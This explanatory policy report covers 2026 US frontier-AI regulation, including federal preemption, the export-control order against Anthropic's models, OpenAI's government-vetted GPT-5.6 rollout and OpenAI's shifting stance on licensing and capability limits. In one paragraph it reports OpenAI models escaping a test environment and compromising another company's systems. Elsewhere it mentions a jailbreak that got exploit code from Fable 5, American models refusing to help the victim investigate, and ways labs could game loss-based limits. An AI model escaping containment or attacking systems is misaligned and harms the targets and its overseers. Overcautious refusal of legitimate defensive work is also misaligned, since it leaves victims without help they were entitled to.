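Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules for the people and businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. The bill has no protections for whistleblowers, but it does not list such protections among the subjects it overrides, so California's should survive.

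The word "new" could lead a court to let California go on enforcing SB 53, since its duties were in force before the federal law. The sponsors intend the opposite. The summary from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Congress could settle this by naming the three laws in the bill.

Section 9 has no expiry date, unlike the June draft, and no delayed start. If the next Congress passed the July text and the president signed it on March 1, 2027, Section 9 would take effect that day.

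| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | State duties in the three areas end; developers owe a federal report with each new model |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for Commerce to open its incident reporting system and write its main rules |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and hire their first auditor |
| A year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to take on the work | Very large developers must hire one |

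Khan wrote about OpenAI's blueprint a month before the sponsors introduced this bill, but the bill has the flaw Khan warned of. For up to six months, no state or federal office might be able to receive a mandatory incident report. For a year, large developers would have no legal duty to keep the safety frameworks that SB 53 now makes them publish and follow. They would probably keep them anyway, since they would need them again in 2028, but a company that wanted to drop an inconvenient promise could legally do so that year. Postponing section 9 until the federal duties begin would fix most of these problems.

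### From committee to the November election

The House did not vote on any of these bills before the election. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). No committee had approved the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after July 23, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

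Johnson had signalled that AI would wait until after the election, although Congress had both proposals and interest. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. On September 16, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking the House leadership to act at once, according to Trahan's office in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The leadership did make time that day for a part of AI policy that affected voters' utility bills. The House passed a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centers use, according to an Associated Press story carried by Saxena's outlet, Broadband Breakfast.

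By early December, Congress had not granted either of Altman's June requests. It had not required approval for new models, which suited OpenAI, but it had not prohibited such a requirement either. Members had moved toward stronger government powers, and three pending bills would let the government block a model. CAISI had received no additional money, and ABC News still put its allocation at $10 million a year in November. The unanimous committee vote on H.R. 9363 was the closest Congress came to granting either request.

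Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start over in committee. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

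CAISI funding will probably pass more easily than preemption because it has support in both parties. Lofgren told the committee in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment, and the White House has requested more than the $20 million in H.R. 9363. Supporting preemption has already hurt Trahan politically, and by January both California and New York will have laws in force that their members of Congress may not want to give up.

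## How the government restricted model releases without an approval law

In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted the newest models from two AI developers, although Congress had given no agency the power to approve AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under threat of criminal penalties. White House officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to customers the government had approved. The request carried no stated penalty, but OpenAI agreed to it while Anthropic, its main rival, was still under Lutnick's order.

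### Lutnick's letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a Reuters story carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a person close to the company said the US government had also approved the release.

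At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. Within hours, it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

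Officials gave two reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also raised with Anthropic a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

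The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every one it tried, including its older and weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could get the same code from another chatbot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so officials who had the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

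They also disagree about what happened before the letter. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness," Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told the same outlet that officials had asked Anthropic, without giving details, to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Reuters' source said officials first contacted Anthropic that Friday, which would mean the request became a legal order within a day.

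Sacks was an unexpected defender of the order. He had warned in May that voluntary reviews might become compulsory and had helped keep the June order voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to announce the requirement or ask for comments first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military intelligence and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision before.

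Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither fits well. The military intelligence rule concerns users from a fixed list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick's letter also applied to users from other countries, such as a nurse in Canada. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The larger difficulty is whether using Fable involves an "export". The law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions over the internet and receive answers, not the model's weights or source code. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

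The department's best reply is that a foreign rival could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the Harvard essay points out that the rules exempt finished software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which certain answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for barring every foreigner from the whole model.

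Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis plausible on its face. He added that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access and that the House had passed a bill in January to change that. On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

The doubtful legal basis made little difference to Anthropic that weekend, because it faced criminal penalties if it misjudged the law and needed the department's cooperation to get its models back. A company that expects talks to end a ban within weeks has little reason to sue the people it is negotiating with.

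Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, although State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications. Kessler would not confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. This seems inconsistent with Transformer's report that CAISI's tests, run days before the letter, had little influence on it.

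### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined one of the meetings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 100. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

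Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so if its researchers thought this of the old safeguards, they did not share the concern behind his order.

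According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also publicly promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic described some of these promises as a continuation of earlier work, and it might have made them all even without the controls. The June order makes early access optional, but Anthropic would now find it awkward to decline a review.

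The government was still involved on June 30, when Anthropic was coordinating with officials to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and foreign partners. That may be why S&P Global described the order as only partially reversed, while Anthropic said the controls were gone.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been working with the administration on releasing GPT-5.6 since before June 12. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

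Altman told his staff about the plan on Wednesday, June 24. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He added that OpenAI had told officials that this was "not our preferred long term model", and said he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

Lutnick, who had shut off Anthropic's models twelve days earlier, also called Altman that week, after OpenAI had explained its plans to senior officials. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that he warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Axios' source described the conversation more mildly, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

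The preview began on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, officials had approved each of the roughly 20 partners that got access. Altman's memo to his own staff is probably more candid than OpenAI's public wording, which could describe a company that merely keeps officials informed.

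OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that offered the strongest path to a wider release. It said the arrangement should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from defenders and other users. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, fell below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. Sol found flaws in two web browsers' code and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not complete a working attack on its own. OpenAI also cited the limits of such tests as a reason for a phased release, so some of the caution may have come from the company rather than the government.

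On July 7 a source told Axios that OpenAI had the green light for a broad launch. CAISI had done more testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official objected to the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he had dealt with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If the changes fixed real weaknesses, the delay did some good. By Altman's account, the process was much like the testing proposed in the blueprint, in which experts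 advise and the developer improves its product.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement for all foreign nationals | Request for a limited preview |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first; about 100 US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 days | About 20 approved partners |
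| Duration | 18 days, to June 30 | 13 days, to July 9 |

The White House official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have launched on June 26 without breaking any rule in the June order. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that the administration believed had refused a request. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. OpenAI's agreement was legally voluntary, but the company had good reason to expect a compulsory restriction if it declined.

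The delay was fairly short. By July 9, the administration had been involved with GPT-5.6 for at least 27 days, close to the 30 days of access that the June order allows. But under the order, developers and officials choose the early partners together, and officials have no power to reject a customer.

### The senators' letter and the July incident

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and three other officials about both cases, calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, signed the letter, and his press release described the responses to the two companies as "haphazard" (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

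Some of their nine questions concerned details of the June cases. The senators asked how a company could rebut the evidence against its model or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what law let officials seek changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls, and whether anyone kept a record of such requests. These questions are relevant to the "many changes" OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 while it waited for a wider release.

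The senators' main argument was that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will plan around the risk, and some will choose Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese developer, which roughly doubled after June 12. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that companies mainly choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, but he agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse.

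In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised another company's systems. The senators cited the incident as proof that the government "cannot be passive". They also used it to argue against excessive caution, because the attacked company had used a Chinese model to investigate after American models refused to help. In the House, Jay Obernolte had cited the incident to argue for a stronger CAISI, and other members had cited it to argue for a power to shut down dangerous models. The incident is a poor argument for restricting releases, because it happened during an internal test, before customer access was at issue.

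The senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law. Kessler had been less enthusiastic about that in July. He expected the government to develop more rules on releases. But when Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

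### The draft order for an industry regulator

Some administration officials were working on a more regular system. The administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a July story from Bloomberg. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency supervises it.

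Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan that week. Under his plan, a board of independent technical experts would review models within a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised it. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas proposed such a body in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and by the end of July Bessent also wanted one.

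Officials then circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies making state-of-the-art models. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information, which reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the order had stalled.

Such a body would put technical experts between developers and a cabinet secretary, and would hold every company to the same standards. It would also let the largest developers pay for, and probably shape, the rules their smaller competitors must meet. An executive order could not easily make it binding. Federal law requires brokers to join a body like FINRA, but Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI developers. A voluntary body would leave officials with the same choice they faced in June when a company said no.

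In September, Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The objection to White House control also applies to the draft order, to the extent that its federal supervisor answers to the president.

### What the June cases imply for an approval law

Rozenshtein concluded from the June 12 letter that Congress must set standards and a process if the federal government is going to decide whether frontier models can be available. Anthropic supported the same remedy. Even on the night it lost its models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

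A statute might have helped Anthropic, depending on its terms. Under Anthropic's framework, officials would have had to show a significant risk of catastrophe, and a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new should not meet that standard. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would have helped the company less. Under that bill, a developer might wait 40 days for a judge to hear its case, while the actual ban ended after 18 days. The bill's limits also would not have applied to Lutnick's order, because he cited the danger of foreign military use.

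Critics of government control see the same events as a preview of how officials would use an approval power. The R Street Institute points out that Anthropic did not ask users their nationality when they signed up, that anyone can hide their location with commercial software, and that an American could still have passed the model's answers to a foreigner. The order therefore cut off every legitimate user but offered little protection against a determined spy. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's use of its existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime".

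There is also reason to worry about favouritism. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June 12 order. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, on September 25.

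That history makes a vindictive motive for the June order possible but does not prove it. Two weeks later, officials restricted GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities, although OpenAI had praised Trump's executive order and had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, letting it keep some customers and negotiate before its launch. Favouritism would explain that, but so would the timing, because holding back an unreleased model is much simpler than recalling one already in use.

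The critics' best point is that both the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would give power over model releases to the commerce secretary, the position Lutnick held when he sent his letter. Although a statute cannot give an official good judgement, it can require evidence, a hearing and a deadline, none of which Lutnick had to provide in June. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence for a law that limits when officials may intervene than for one that requires approval before every new model's release.

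## How OpenAI's position on approvals changed from 2023 to late 2026

In May 2023, Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. By May 2025 he opposed required approval, and OpenAI had not resumed supporting it by early December 2026. During 2026 the company accepted more oversight of other kinds, including compulsory testing, audits and monitoring. In November it proposed limits on how capable models may become.

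| Date | Position of OpenAI or Altman | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A licensing agency for models above a threshold | Yes |
| August 2024 | Against California's SB 1047, in favour of federal policy | OpenAI opposed a bill that would have let a court do so |
| May 2025 | Against required approval, in favour of light federal rules | No |
| June 2026 | Mandatory CAISI testing with a deadline | No |
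| September 2026 | The June plan, plus mandatory monitoring and notice of break-ins | No |
| November 2026 | Limits on AI ability that developers agree on | OpenAI proposed no such power |

### The licensing agency of 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senators who later wrote the 2025 testing bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked him which rules he would write. Altman said Congress should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He said Congress should also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

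This went further than pre-release approval, because "any effort" includes building a model as well as releasing it. A company without a licence could not legally have trained a model above the threshold, even for internal use. Altman told the senators that it would be easiest to base the threshold on computing power but better to base it on a model's abilities. One of his examples was the ability to help create new biological agents.

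Six days later, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. They also suggested that developers might agree, with the authority's backing, to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year.

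They wanted no licences or audits for weaker systems. The Decoder quoted their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". They considered the risks of the systems then on the market similar to those of other internet technologies, so their proposed licence would have applied to future products, not the ones OpenAI was selling. In June 2023 the company told the Commerce Department that it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Licensing was therefore OpenAI's official policy, not just something Altman had improvised in answer to a senator.

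### Opposition to SB 1047

A year later, California legislators considered a milder rule. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. They would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. But the bill prohibited releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

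Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier AI. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its engineers lived, and that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

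Kwon objected mainly to a state making the rules, so the letter does not show that OpenAI had given up on federal licensing. But the company was not pressing Congress to require licences either. That summer it endorsed a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would have written the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, into law. The institute tested models only if their developers agreed. OpenAI had begun to support a stronger federal testing body that could not block models almost two years before Altman asked Congress for the same thing.

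Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, accused Altman of calling for regulation in general but opposing it once legislators had a real bill. OpenAI rejected that description. The critics had a point, because SB 1047 was weaker than the licensing requirement Altman had requested and included the audits he had listed. But nobody had offered OpenAI the federal system it said it preferred, so its willingness to accept one was untested.

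### "Disastrous"

In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Lehane (2025) sent the White House science office OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan. He began by quoting a Trump executive order on keeping America's "global dominance" in AI. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, in which companies would get relief from state AI bills. That week Axios (2025) wrote that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

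Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the AI race if the United States followed Europe and set up a heavy-handed process of prior government approval. Altman said that would be "disastrous". He asked instead for a single, light federal framework that companies could understand and that would let them move quickly.

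That answer made the change since 2023 clear. Cruz had described a burdensome European system, so Altman could still have said that he favoured a narrow licence for a few very dangerous models, but he did not mention one. He told the senators that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

OpenAI still accepted that some systems should not go on the market. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and suggested that the leading developers agree on shared safety principles. But it did not propose an official to decide whether a company could control its system.

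By June 2026, Altman had opposed approvals for at least 13 months. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing in the blueprint was new, because in 2025 the company had asked only for a voluntary partnership.

### Altman's answers on July 29

In his July article on state and federal action, Lehane wrote that democratic governments, not the labs alone, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety. He described federal testing and audits but no federal power to stop a release. He also quoted Altman's proposal in the *Financial Times* for a US-led international forum that would offer AI technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Under that plan, a country that broke the rules could lose access, but an American developer that ignored a test result would face no such penalty unless the forum's members added one.

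Altman returned to Washington on July 29, a week after the disclosure that OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) relays reports from Bloomberg, Politico and CNBC. Altman told reporters he had not discussed particular bills with lawmakers but was "certainly" in favour of legislation on cybersecurity guardrails. According to Politico, he said the government should be able to test models with new levels of ability, but did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting.

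OpenAI had already committed to mandatory testing in the blueprint, so Altman's answer was more cautious than his company's policy. "Vetting" can mean either testing a model or deciding whether to allow its release, and he may have been avoiding the second meaning. Politico also asked when, or whether, OpenAI would release its next model. Altman replied, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about." The limited launch of GPT-5.6 had ended less than three weeks earlier, and he was treating release timing as something to discuss with officials, although no law required him to.

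### What OpenAI meant by a "gate"

On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The Next Web listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among his requests. A request by OpenAI for a gate that the government controlled would have reversed the position Altman took to Washington in June.

Lehane used the word "gate" once, for a check on Astra that OpenAI imposed on itself and ran. He did not say what score a model needed to pass, but he wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard. OpenAI must therefore complete the test under its own rules, and the government cannot veto the result.

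Lehane's September text extended OpenAI's June position without reversing it. He referred readers to the June blueprint's "common testing and independent-assessment requirements" for the duties he wanted Congress to impose. He neither repeated nor withdrew the blueprint's rule that testers may not block a release. He added a duty to monitor models for misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways its makers did not intend. He also wanted developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model got past its security controls during development or testing and reached protected systems or data.

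One passage from Lehane could still support a stronger law than OpenAI described. Lehane wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", but did not say who would judge the demonstration, or when. A yearly audit after release would fit the blueprint, but requiring an agency to accept the demonstration before release would amount to pre-release approval.

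Lehane also wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when AI development should slow or stop. For example, a bar might require a company's monitors to catch 95% of planted attempts at sabotage before the company trained a stronger model. A company whose monitors caught only 80% would have to pause training. That would delay the next model more than a refused release would, because the company would not have the model even for internal use. Lehane did not say whether a regulator could enforce the pause or the company would decide for itself that it had fallen short. OpenAI was therefore open, at least in principle, to stricter limits in September than in June, but it had not said that the government should enforce them.

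### The endorsements of September

Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 would require protections for children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require companies that make DNA to order, or sell machines that make it, to follow federal screening standards. As he described them, none of these bills would let the state stop the release of a frontier model.

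OpenAI endorsed the four bills after the legislature had already passed them, so its support could only influence the governor. The Next Web reported that Newsom had signed two of them on the Tuesday, the day before Lehane published his article describing all four as on their way to the governor. Lehane wrote, however, that OpenAI had previously not endorsed some of the bills and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

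Lehane listed California's SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, but The Next Web said OpenAI originally opposed it and later tried to toughen it. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires audits. Because Encode has often criticised OpenAI, his reaction is better evidence of a real shift than the company's account of its own record.

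The company went further on September 15, when Lehane backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News reported that OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency, and OpenAI's statements that month do not show that it accepted this power. Lehane had written six days earlier that the company would support serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently. OpenAI could therefore accept an emergency power to get a federal law, but he did not promise that it would.

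### Pacing without waiting for Congress

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on developers to "pace the frontier" and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Without a waiver, competitors that agree to slow their work may be breaking antitrust law. Altman backed the call on September 12. Two days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, he wrote on X that he welcomed a federal framework but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before starting.

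Altman said OpenAI was now writing a safety case before any training run it expected to "significantly increase capability". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Altman argued that the industry's older safety policies focused on the release of finished models and did not cover their development.

OpenAI was thus starting to control the stage before training, which Altman's 2023 licence would have covered. The June testing plan applies only later. A safety case written before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built. But OpenAI would both write the safety case and decide whether it was good enough, whereas under Altman's 2023 proposal the licensing agency would have decided.

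In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, OpenAI applied the same approach to other countries. It called for a US-led system linking national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed that an international body be able to restrict how widely a company deployed a model.

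### "Speed limits" and a yardstick for AI ability

On November 1, two days before the midterm elections, OpenAI told VandeHei and Allen (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that it planned to propose "speed limits" (mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems) and push Congress harder to adopt them. Lehane's team had been collecting policy proposals since August, some new and some repackaged. Its campaign would begin in the weeks after the election, before the new Congress arrived, and would also cover data centers, jobs and international cooperation.

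The phrase suggests a general rule for all developers. Drivers must obey a speed limit but don't need permission for each trip, whereas a licensing agency decides who may drive at all. Lehane did not explain how compliance would be measured or who would fine violators.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a speedometer later that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted developers to share a measure called perplexity. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, called a token. If the model gives probability pₜ to the token that actually comes next at position t, its average loss over N tokens is

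L = −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose that a model gives the four actual tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.01, so the loss is about 1.15 and the perplexity about 3.2. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Better models are less surprised by new text and have lower perplexity.

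In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5, according to Kaplan (2026). He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

Altman and Brockman made this company policy on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They considered it essential to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much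 smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

This revives an idea from 2023, when the two men and Sutskever suggested limiting the yearly growth of AI ability. An international authority would have backed that limit, with powers to inspect companies and restrict what they deployed. In the plan Pachocki outlined, the labs would make the commitments themselves. OpenAI had become specific about what to measure, but it had stopped proposing a public body that could restrict deployment.

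Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about learning technology, called the November text a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the text as it stood, because developers may move a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient if they can revise it and nobody else enforces it. It is too harsh if the labs adopt firm numbers, because outsiders can see when a company crosses a published limit.

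Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve, a figure labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs can game it, and it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. It teaches models much of what they know about writing code and solving science problems, but it does not affect pretraining loss. Suppose two labs have models with the same pretraining loss, just short of a limit on that loss. One releases its model after a little further training, while the other spends a year rewarding its model for breaking into computers. The second model is far more dangerous, but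 both comply with the limit. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its product only through training that the limit does not cover.

A lab can game a perplexity score simply by choosing different units. Suppose a model's total loss on a text is 500. If its software divides the text into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. If it uses longer tokens and divides the same text into only 200, the loss per token is 2.5 and the perplexity is about 12.2. The model looks much weaker in the second case, although it predicts the text equally well. Labs could prevent this by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to agree on which texts to use and keep them out of the training data.

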